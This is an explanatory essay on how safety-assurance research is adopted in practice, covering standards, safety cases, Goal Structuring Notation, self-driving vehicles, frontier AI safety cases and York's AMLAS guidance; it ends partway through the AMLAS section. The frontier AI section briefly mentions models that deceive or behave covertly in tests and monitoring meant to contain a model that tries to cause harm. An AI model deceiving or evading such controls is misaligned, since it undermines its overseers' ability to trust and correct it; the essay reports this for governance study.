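# Which Safety and Assurance Research Changes Engineering Practice

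## How research influence on engineers can be traced

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance research develops methods for specifying what a system must and must not do, proving or testing that it complies, monitoring it while it runs, and arguing from the results that people can rely on it. All of this is harder for autonomous systems, which act without direct human control, because nobody can fully describe their surroundings in advance. Many also contain machine-learned components, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neighbouring field, AI alignment, develops techniques meant to make an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. Both fields publish a lot, but only some of the research changes what engineers build, test or release.

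*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies from a workshop of thirty specialists, including a drone for inspecting underground mines. Satellite positioning does not reach into a mine and signals can fail, so the drone must be able to retrace its path and land by itself. Its developers listed the hazards (flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment, in the worst case causing a fire or an explosion), derived safety requirements from them, and gathered evidence in the laboratory and in a simulator. The result holds for that drone in that kind of mine. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of an earlier workshop series, stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, with its particular environment, assumptions and expected faults. An adopter can therefore reuse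 the method in a paper, but must repeat the assurance work for its own system.

Four groups might use such a method. Safety engineers identify hazards and write the argument that the product is safe. Machine-learning developers train and test the learned component, and want something that runs inside their existing tools. Assessors check the argument for a certifier or a customer, and need criteria they can apply consistently across companies. Regulators decide whether the system may operate. A proof technique that satisfies an assessor may be far too slow for a developer who retrains a model every week. Topcu and colleagues see the lack of clear, agreed requirements as a serious bottleneck. They think that if researchers settled on common requirements, much as machine-learning researchers settled on common datasets, practitioners and regulators would have a reason to adopt the research.

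Farrell and colleagues report that academia already has techniques for some of the open problems, but that these "have not had the required cut-through" into regular practice. Most of the people at the workshop were academics, so this is mainly the view of those who develop the techniques. The intended users might say that the techniques do not fit their work.

### How a standard is made

Much of the exchange between research and engineering happens through standards. A standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Two of the largest standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations.

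A standard starts as a proposal, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether it is needed. By ISO's account, at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. The experts form a working group and write drafts until they agree. They take part as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, so this is the easiest stage for a researcher to introduce a technique. The parent committee comments on the text, and an enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies for a three-month ballot. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Before publication, a final draft goes to a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, outside organisations with liaison status can comment, and in some categories send experts to working groups,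 but they cannot vote. Standards bodies generally review a document at least once every five years, and will probably have to do so more often because of AI, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*.

Besides the full International Standard, the 2018 edition of the ISO/IEC drafting rules defines the Technical Specification, for subjects where the technology is still developing or consensus is in doubt; the Publicly Available Specification, for urgent market needs; and the Technical Report, for information such as survey data or the state of the art. A new technique has a better chance of entering one of these documents than a full International Standard.

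It also matters where in a standard a technique appears. Normative text sets out the provisions, and informative text explains them, gives background or offers examples. Anyone who claims conformity must meet every requirement in the normative text, marked by the word "shall". The word "should" marks a recommendation, which a company may decline and still conform, so a technique can appear in normative text without binding anyone. Under the ISO/IEC rules, no one is obliged to follow a standard, including its "shall" requirements, until a law or a contract refers to it.

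Two further drafting rules affect which research gets into a standard. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and favours techniques that produce a measurement. Where possible, they should also specify performance and leave the design open. A committee that follows this advice may turn a research idea into a required result without naming the method that inspired it.

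### Five levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean very different things, which a hypothetical example helps to distinguish. Suppose a university group publishes a test for software that detects pedestrians in images from a vehicle's camera. The test gradually increases artificial sun glare in the images and records the glare brightness at which the software first misses a person. The group calls this brightness the glare margin.

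| Level of adoption | What happens to the glare margin | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by researchers | Sixty later papers mention it | Citation databases |
| Named in a standard or guidance | A Technical Report on driver assistance lists it in an annex of possible tests | The published document |
| Required by a rule or customer | A city buying buses demands the figure from every bidder | The regulation or the contract |
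| Used routinely | A supplier's developers compute it for every new version of their detector | Internal procedures, engineers' own accounts |
| Decisive for a design or release | A new version does worse in low sun, and the supplier holds it back until it has added a radar | Design and release records, seldom public |

Uptake means documented use outside the research community, at any level above citation. A technique can reach the levels in any order. The supplier's developers, for example, might have read the paper and started using the test before any committee had heard of it. A technique can also reach one level and go no higher. A bidder can compute the glare margin once because the contract requires it, file the number and change nothing. Only a decision about a design or a release shows that the research changed a product, and such decisions are the hardest level of uptake for an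 outsider to document.

### Three kinds of evidence, and how each misleads

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they come from other researchers, who may have no contact with engineers. Citation counts also include papers that attack a technique along with those that apply it, and they vary between databases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, looked up the 1985 paper in which Samuel Redwine and William Riddle asked how long software technologies take to mature, and found 57 citations in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) database and 242 in Google Scholar. To learn what those citations meant, Locklear had to sort the citing papers by hand into those that applied the 1985 model, those that referred to it directly and those that referred to it only indirectly.

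References in standards and official guidance are closer to practice, but they can overstate influence or miss it. A reference may be in an informative annex or a bibliography, where no one has to act on it. It may also be there because the technique's inventor was in the working group and persuaded the other members, which is little evidence of demand from engineers. Conversely, a requirement that specifies only performance can be based entirely on a piece of research without citing it.

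That leaves industry cases, in which a company or its academic partner describes a technique at work. These are the only evidence for the upper levels of adoption, but the people who write them usually have an interest in success, because companies want to look careful and universities need to convince funders. A project that dropped the technique after three months is seldom written up. The effect on reported results can be seen in the literature on software inspections, in which colleagues systematically read each other's code and documents for faults. *The Impact Project*, by Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues, notes that reported effects vary widely, and that successful companies report finding up to 95% of defects before testing and halving the cost of new code. A prospective adopter can learn very little about the ordinary result from an "up to" figure reported by successful firms.

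The Impact Project was the most serious attempt so far to overcome these biases. ACM SIGSOFT, the ACM's software engineering group, set it up to determine, area by area, whether software engineering research had affected practice. Teams of up to ten experts from universities and industry searched the literature and conducted interviews, with help from Michael Mahoney, a historian of technology at Princeton. A later study in the series, Boehm and Valerdi's *Impact of Software Resource Estimation Research on Practice*, added surveys of users. The project had a stake in the result, because one of its stated aims was to teach funders about the return on past research spending.

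Its study of configuration management, the tools that keep track of the many versions of a program's files, is the most instructive. The team included academics and chief architects from two large vendors. Its members knew one another fairly well and expected to agree quickly on who had invented what. Instead, the researchers claimed almost every idea and dismissed the building of tools as "engineering common sense", while the vendors claimed to have invented whatever they needed and dismissed the research in the same words. According to panel slides from ACM SIGSOFT, vendors tended to credit research for algorithms and reusable code, but not for concepts or architectures. Because a concept looks obvious once everyone has absorbed it, while code still carries a record of where it came from, interviews with industry will undercount exactly the research that changed how engineers think.

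The team checked publications and working systems to settle the matter as far as it could. It also found that much of the influence came through people, as architects of the leading products kept attending the same workshop series and researchers moved between universities and companies. Such influence can leave no reference at all, and a defence scientist has made the same point about university guidance on machine-learned components. Historians can then use the order of events as evidence. In 1975 John Goodenough argued that a programming language should tie each error-handling routine to the statement that might fail, and the languages CLU, Ada, C++ and Java all later did so. This sequence makes influence likely, but later designers may have met the same problem and found the same answer independently.

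### Earlier studies of how techniques spread

Redwine and Riddle examined software technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). They divided each technology's path to widespread use into six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, trial and improvement inside the group that built it, trial and improvement outside that group, and popularization. The last phase had milestones at 40% and 70% of the community. Their main result, as reported in Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1998), was that a technology took an average of 17 years to go from a formulated concept to the point where it could be popularized. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest took 23.

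The average may not be reliable. Pfleeger objects that the study counted everything from a single idea to a military regulation as a "technology", and that many techniques suit only part of the profession, so slow spread may just mean that a technique was promoted to the wrong audience. Locklear reports that Redwine and Riddle themselves thought they had too few cases to describe a normal course, and doubted that anyone could predict one technology's timetable from another's. Their list of conditions has held up better than the average. They saw little point in pushing for wide use without a recognised need, a well-developed concept, committed management, training and earlier good experience.

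Everett Rogers, a sociologist who began with the spread of new farming methods, approached the question from the adopter's side. Rogers named five attributes of an innovation, as potential users perceive them, that govern how fast it spreads:

- relative advantage: how much better it is than what it replaces;
- compatibility: how well it agrees with the user's values and habits;
- complexity: how hard it is to use, which slows it down;
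- trialability: whether people can experiment before they commit;
- observability: whether others can see the results.

A health study that uses the theory, *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, reports that these attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. Most of the research behind the theory concerns individuals who are free to choose, whereas a regulator limits an aircraft maker's choices.

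Safety techniques also have the handicap of a delayed reward. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002), a paper on preventing addiction, argues that preventive measures spread slowly in part because people must act now to avoid something unwanted later. For a safety engineer, the reward is an accident that does not happen, which is very hard to observe.

None of these studies treats adoption as proof of merit. Pfleeger recalls that the British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. Pfleeger also recalls that many companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving software development, before anyone had begun to measure its effects.

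### Six rival predictors

From this literature, and from what engineers and AI developers commonly say, come six explanations of why one technique spreads and another stalls.

- Low cost. Engineers adopt what takes little money, delay and effort. In AI the bill can include lost capability, and researchers call the whole of it the alignment tax. Redwine and Riddle counted high cost among the things that slow a technology down.
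- Compulsion. A law, a regulator or a customer demands the technique. Pfleeger takes the name "rule model" for this from Marvin Zelkowitz, who studied technology transfer at NASA, and expects it to work on the most reluctant adopters.
- Fit with existing work. The technique extends tools and procedures that engineers already have. This is close to Rogers's compatibility, and Redwine and Riddle found that incremental extensions caught on fairly quickly.
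- Measurable advantage over a baseline, meaning the simpler or existing method. Someone has compared the two and the new one wins by a stated amount, a test that most published safety guidance has never faced.
- Authors inside the adopting organisation. The inventors work where the technique is to be used, or move there. Pfleeger cites research that found personal contact between developer and user to be the most common and most effective route.
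- A preceding accident. A disaster makes the need plain and the delayed reward easy to imagine. Redwine and Riddle observed almost instant adoption where people already recognised a crucial need.

Eight cases are too few to establish any of these predictors as a statistical law. Redwine and Riddle had roughly twice as many and declined to forecast from them. The eight are not a random sample, because each left enough documents to follow, which excludes techniques that vanished after their first paper. The predictors also tend to occur together. An author inside a company will usually design something that fits the company's tools and costs it little, and an accident often leads to a rule, so a success may have three explanations at once. A single case can more easily refute a general claim than establish one. For example, one company that adopted a safety technique voluntarily is enough to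 refute the claim that nothing spreads without compulsion.

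## Safety cases: from British heavy industry to self-driving cars and AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Under prescriptive rules, a regulator lists technical requirements and a company shows that it has met them. Where the law requires a safety case, the regulator sets goals, and the company must develop and defend its own argument that its reactor or railway meets them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the move to safety cases as a shift of responsibility back onto developers and operators.

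### From accidents to regulations

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six safety-critical industries in Britain and found that the history of requiring safety cases was closely linked to famous accidents. Four of the industries show how the requirement arose.

| Industry | What came first | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fire in the Windscale reactor, 1957 | Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965 |
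| Offshore oil and gas | Explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, 1988 | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations, first issued in 1992 |
| Railways | Fire at King's Cross, 1987; crash at Clapham, 1988; privatisation | Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 |
| Defence | No particular accident | Defence Standard 00-56, from its second issue in 1996 |

Accidents made the need for safety cases plain, but there were other reasons to adopt them. Privatisation split the railway among many firms, and the company that controlled the track had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases. In the nuclear industry, the cost and technical problems of Britain's gas-cooled reactors led the state electricity board to consider an American pressurised-water design. The public inquiry into that choice, set up in 1983, took almost two years and worked largely from the proposed reactor's safety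 case. This safety case was near the top level of adoption because people debated it before deciding whether to build the reactor.

A British safety case has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not that nothing can go wrong. A 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee established that an operator must keep reducing a risk until the money or effort needed to reduce it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard leaves a lot to judgement, which the safety case has to record. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wanted the operator to be the main reader of the safety case and the regulator only the second.

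### A notation for the argument

By the mid-1990s, safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive to produce, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Development*. Nearly all of them presented the argument in prose, and readers struggled to find it.

The three authors' group at the University of York developed an alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree. The university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, written for a national assessment of research, describes how the researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. In that model, a stated reason connects data to the claim they support. Engineers at the partner companies, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, needed to see their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with the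 goal trees that software engineers were using to break down requirements. Early users got promising results but applied the notation inconsistently. In response, Tim Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994, developed clear definitions and a step-by-step method, which he set out in his 1999 doctoral thesis.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises Kelly's method in six steps, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical driverless shuttle. The shuttle carries visitors round a university campus and detects pedestrians with a thermal camera. One hazard is that it hits someone crossing its path.

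| Step | Element and shape | What the shuttle's engineers write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Goal (rectangle) | G1: The risk of the shuttle hitting a pedestrian on the campus loop is acceptably low |
| 2. Define its terms | Context (rounded box) | C1: The loop is the one on the site map, with a limit of 20 km/h. C2: "Acceptably low" means ALARP |
| 3. Choose how to argue | Strategy (parallelogram) | St1: Show that the shuttle sees a pedestrian in time and then stops in time |
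| 4. State what the strategy relies on | Assumption (oval marked "A") | A1: Pedestrians are always warmer than the background |
| 5. Break the claim down | Goals (rectangles) | G2: The shuttle detects any pedestrian in its path from at least 15 metres. G3: It stops within 8 metres |
| 6. Point to the evidence | Solutions (circles) | Sn1, under G2: 2,000 staged crossings in March and April without a miss. Sn2, under G3: brake tests on wet and dry roads |

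The distances are consistent. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels 2.8 metres before slowing, then another 5.1 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared, for a total stopping distance of 7.9 metres. The evidence for G2 is weaker than it looks, because 2,000 crossings without a miss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as about 0.15%. The engineers would have to argue that this rate is low enough.

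Now suppose the shuttle is still running in summer. On a July morning the sun warms the asphalt to the temperature of a pedestrian's skin and clothes, and the person fades from the thermal image, so A1 is false. The spring trials happened as reported and the brakes still work, but G2 no longer follows from the evidence, so G1 has lost its support. There is no longer a good reason to believe the shuttle won't hit someone, though nobody has shown that it will. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge undercutting, and reserves "rebuttal" for evidence that a claim is untrue.

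*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives a similar example, an infrared camera that detects workers. The camera relies on body heat showing through their clothes, so the operating company may have to restrict what they wear. The shuttle's owner could add a laser scanner, or suspend the service whenever the road is close to skin temperature. Either choice changes the argument and requires new evidence. The notation puts the assumption in a labelled oval where a reviewer can question it, but somebody still has to realise that a hot road in July could make it false.

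### How GSN reached engineers

On 13 September 2013, York looked up the founding papers in Google Scholar. Kelly's thesis had 325 citations. A 1997 paper by Kelly and McDermid on reusable argument patterns had 74, the paper by Wilson and colleagues had 54, and McDermid's 1994 paper on software support for safety arguments had 49 (only 14 in the Scopus database). These counts are modest for work up to nineteen years old.

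Engineers used GSN much more widely than that suggests. By the same date the consultancy Adelard had licensed its safety case software to 3,000 users, most of whom used it to draw GSN diagrams, and Adelard reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) repeats the 75% figure as evidence from 2014, but the figure comes, through York's account, from Adelard, which sells the software. Original documents confirm that GSN was in use. *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains the symbols to readers of the safety case for the Tornado combat aircraft, who evidently could not yet be expected to know them.

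By York's account, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol required GSN arguments in safety case reports from 2006, and both the US guidance on infusion pumps and the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, cite Kelly's thesis. The ISO 26262 citation shows how a reference in a standard can mislead. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering* reports that Kelly joined the British committee specifically to draft the material on safety cases in Part 10 of the standard, which is a non-binding guideline. McDermid was the lead author of a later edition of Defence Standard 00-56. York also trained the users through a master's degree in safety-critical systems, taught since 1995, and short courses that reached 666 people from 111 organisations between 2013 and 2020.

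York wrote both accounts to demonstrate its own influence, so they contain no failures. Still, the order of events makes sense. Regulations already required thousands of engineers to write safety cases before GSN existed, and GSN made that work easier. Outside air traffic management, few of them had to use a diagram.

York's later inventions were less widely used. In 2021 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins noted in *Safety Cases* that very little reuse of argument patterns had been reported, particularly between organisations, and that wider adoption of modular safety cases remained an open question.

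### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Industries adopted the safety case because it seemed sensible. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. A 2006 review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Serious railway accidents kept declining through the years when safety cases came in, but privatisation was changing the industry at the same time, so safety cases may not have caused the decline. Airliners very rarely crash, even though their certification does not require a safety case.

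In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Both critics and defenders of the method therefore quote his report.

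Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warned their own field about the lack of evidence for safety cases. All three work at York, so they had little to gain from the warning. They list decades of research on notations, automation, formal logic and the measurement of confidence, but very little on whether the method works. They call the success stories from large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They concede that the same is true of most safety activities, and that weak evidence does not mean a method has no value. But a safety case always costs money that engineers could have spent on something else, so the useful question is whether and where it works better than the alternatives.

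They sketch a study that would help to answer it. Teams working on airborne software would produce a GSN safety case, a detailed log of hazards, or the usual documents under the aviation software standard DO-178C. Researchers would interview and observe the engineers to find out how well they understood the ways software failures lead to hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. A more rigorous argument might plausibly make very little difference to conventional wheel-braking software but reduce accidents and incidents in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, safety cases are worth the expense mainly for new kinds of system. They admit that the study would be expensive, and that managers are unlikely to pay for assuring the same system twice.

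The available evidence comes from interviews instead. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people and interviewed nine, for 45 to 60 minutes each. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but applied to any important property, such as security.) The nine included developers, safety analysts, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers, with between six and 25 years of experience. Interviewees then rated the themes from the interviews on a scale from 1 to 5. The top-rated benefits were better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety, at 3.86 each, followed by help with new systems that no regulation covers yet, at 3.71. Whole-number ratings can produce those averages only if seven of the nine replied. The worst problem was navigating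 a very large argument, followed by keeping it up to date when the software changed.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, asked a larger group a narrower question. They sent 29 invitations through their professional networks and held 19 structured interviews, which two analysts coded line by line. The participants had worked in assurance for 16 years on average. Thirteen were in North America, and nine had worked on assurance cases for cars. Twelve gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for writing assurance cases, and twelve gave the value of setting out the argument. Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN. Such notations were rare in a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners that Diemert and colleagues discuss. Their use has probably grown since then, but the two samples differ too much to measure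 by how much.

Researchers have spent nearly two decades on formulas that calculate how far to trust a safety argument, but only two of the 19 practitioners had used one on a real system. Thirteen others knew of such methods but had never done so. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of the methods, and one had a positive opinion. Practitioners doubted the results and did not want to defend a figure like 86% to a regulator. Their doubt was reasonable, because two other researchers had tried to reproduce the published worked examples with minimal success. All 19 relied on people reviewing the argument, and 12 also used "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false. One participant's company first tried defeaters after it had produced safety cases for several releases, and it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed.

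Neither study can show that safety cases prevent accidents. Both recruited people who already work with safety cases, and anyone who had tried the method and given it up was unlikely to be invited. Even among these users, only six of the 19 said they had used their assessment of an assurance case to support a decision to deploy.

Hawkins's 2025 method responds to critics of safety cases, above all Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher. Leveson objects that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they often write the case as paperwork after the design is finished. Hawkins thinks a better process can solve these problems but new notations and tools will not. The method requires engineers to stop after each new layer of the argument and look for significant reasons it could be wrong. They can rebut a challenge, change the design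 or the argument, give grounds for confidence, set conditions on how people operate the system, or monitor the system in use. An independent reviewer examines the case later, and the engineers update it when the system changes.

Hawkins's worked example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Searching for challenges reveals allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which the log left out. This method is a sensible answer to Leveson, and the 25 problems one company found are some evidence for it, but it does not answer the question Hawkins helped to ask in 2021. The pump is a simplified illustration, and the 2021 paper describes illustrative case studies as having "explanatory value, but no external validity".

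### Self-driving vehicles

The car industry adopted safety cases late, after ISO 26262 required them for vehicle electronics and software in 2011. Sujan and colleagues found that many of the resulting documents described the development process at great length, and that the industry had not agreed on the purpose of a safety case. Some engineers treated it as a folder for everything the standard required them to produce.

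Machine learning gave developers a better reason to write a real argument. Traditional standards assign each safety function an integrity level according to the risk, then provide tables of measures that are supposed to be sufficient for that level. Adler and Klaes explain why this approach fails for machine learning. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, while trained models for common classification tasks typically get between one in ten and one in 1,000 wrong. There is also no agreed table of measures that would close the gap. A developer therefore has to argue, in a safety case, why its particular combination of camera, model, backup and operating limits is enough.

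UL 4600 is built on that idea. The American standards body UL first published this voluntary standard for autonomous products in 2020. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and lists many topics that the argument should cover. It does not prescribe a notation or set a pass mark for driving. Diemert and colleagues found that practitioners also use such standards informally, as checklists to find gaps in their own arguments.

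The law is also moving towards requiring safety cases for self-driving vehicles. Under Britain's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which is only guidance, organisers should write a safety case and publish a shortened version. In 2022 the Law Commissions recommended that any company seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle be required to submit one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then created the authorisation scheme and left the detailed requirements to regulations. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which national delegates drafted in Geneva between 2024 and 2026, combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. Like other UN vehicle regulations, it takes effect only in countries that apply it.

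Some self-driving companies have already adopted safety cases. Uber's self-driving unit published the structure of its safety case in GSN after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper. Aurora, which bought Uber's unit, published a framework in 2021. In 2025 it announced that it had "closed" its safety case, meaning that it judged the argument and evidence complete, before it sent driverless trucks onto public roads in Texas. This is the clearest example in automated driving of a release that depended on a safety case. However, the announcement is Aurora's own, and outsiders can read the structure of the argument but not most of the evidence.

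### Frontier AI companies

Two papers introduced safety cases to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. One was by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues. That year the UK government's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research programme. According to Feakins and colleagues, the institute's researchers have since helped to write partial arguments that they call sketches and templates. These include an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, and another that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

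Both founding papers justify safety cases by their record in other industries. Clymer and colleagues cite the review by Sujan and colleagues for their use in six industries, but that review found no empirical evidence that safety cases are effective. The record shows only that they are widely used, which is a weaker reason to adopt them than it may seem.

Feakins and colleagues, also from York, make a different complaint, that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to fly rests on careful choices engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of it. In their reading, AI safety cases concentrate on deployment and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. They would like the argument to cover earlier choices too, such as what to remove from the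 training data, and later ones, up to the model's retirement.

Some of their other objections are more technical. In the cyberattack template, a claim that the model poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under that definition, a model with badly specified goals is not a hazard until it causes that much damage.

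The criticism about deployment is largely fair, but the engine is an imperfect comparison. Its designers can usually predict how a change to a blade will affect its strength, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they depend more on testing the finished product. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such uncertain systems, and note that frontier AI has no established standards to derive safety requirements from. Their example, a GSN argument about deceptive models and about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covers the whole life of the model, but parts of it are placeholders and no developer has tried it.

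Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the whole format because a document that sets out to justify a conclusion can distort its writers' thinking, which is close to Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. Greenblatt would rather companies publish reports on how large the risks are. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk from the start of development, but a company eager to release its model would still be writing the safety case.

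York has also proposed an approach of its own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, published in 2025 by Ibrahim Habli and six colleagues, applies one structure to everything from a narrow medical tool to a general-purpose model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Anyone making the argument must weigh safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical evidence to the social setting in which people use the system, and follow established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The approach draws on AMLAS, York's earlier guidance for machine-learned components. The paper's examples, like Hawkins's pump, illustrate how the method could work but don't establish that it works in practice.

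AI companies have published much less than the research literature might suggest. In 2024, Anthropic released three sketches of parts of a safety case for models more dangerous than any it then offered. OpenAI publishes system cards, which report tests and precautions for each model without joining them into an explicit argument. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research also reported that a training method had cut covert misbehaviour in tests from over 10% to under 1%, which Feakins and colleagues call an implicit argument about risk reduction. Google DeepMind gives the safety case the most formal role. Under its February 2025 safety framework, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds can go on general release only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

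It is harder to establish whether any AI release has depended on a safety case. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen documents on AI safety cases from companies, research groups and the AI Security Institute, and none is a completed case for a released model. The list is illustrative, and a company may keep its full argument confidential, as most makers of aircraft and reactors do. But no AI company on the list has published an equivalent of Aurora's announcement that it released a named product only once its safety case was complete.

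## AMLAS: university guidance for assuring machine-learned components

In January 2018 the University of York started the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. It planned from the beginning for people outside universities to use the results. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research and education, contributed £10 million and the university about £2 million. *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), a set of slides, gives two reasons for working with groups in other countries: access to their solutions, and "influence to get solutions disseminated and adopted".

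Other organisations were to do significant parts of the work, and the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) offered them up to £500,000 per project. By the time the programme ended in 2023, it had funded 26 demonstrator projects and trained over 1,000 people, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The two partners now run a £10 million successor, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

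One product of the programme was AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component during the component's development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues later explained the method with a worked example in a journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

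Under AMLAS, engineers write requirements for the data as well as the model, because a trained model has no detailed written specification to which they could trace a hazard. The process has six stages, with eighteen activities and 36 labelled inputs and outputs, such as documents, data sets and test results. Each stage ends with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers fill in with the details of their own component.

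### From a missed stop sign to a fog test

The example in the 2025 paper is a detector that finds road signs in images from a self-driving car's camera. The first stage starts with the car, because a detector can only be dangerous as part of something else. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the detector does not have to succeed in all of them. The car's speed and its braking on a bad road determine how early detection has to begin. This analysis produces three safety requirements:

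- SR1: The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame, because a car that brakes for nothing risks a collision from behind.
- SR3: The detector places a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a misplaced sign may apply to a different road.

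These figures can only be interpreted together with the rest of the car. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second. The car covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds, so the detector gets 60 frames and may miss the sign in three of them. At the same frame rate, a false-alarm probability of just under 1% would produce a phantom stop sign about every ten seconds. The software that decides when to brake must therefore wait until the detector has reported a sign in several frames. It also cannot treat the frames as independent, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

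In the second stage, the engineers translate these requirements into ones a machine-learning developer can measure. Developers commonly score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1. It falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that do not exist, or draws boxes that overlap poorly with the correct ones. The performance requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that MLR1 holds across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and objects that hide up to half of the sign.

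This translation is the most doubtful step in the example. One average now represents three separate limits, and a detector could score 0.90 while missing more of the distant signs than SR1 allows. Box overlap also does not measure distance on the road. An error of 1.2 metres spans eight times as many pixels when the sign is 10 metres away as when it is 80. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must show that the mAP threshold is strict enough to satisfy all three safety requirements. They suggest checking the translation through expert review or simulation, and list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

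The third stage turns the model's requirements into requirements on the data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the sign detector, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on British roads. Every labelled box must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Each type of sign in the Highway Code must have the same number of samples.

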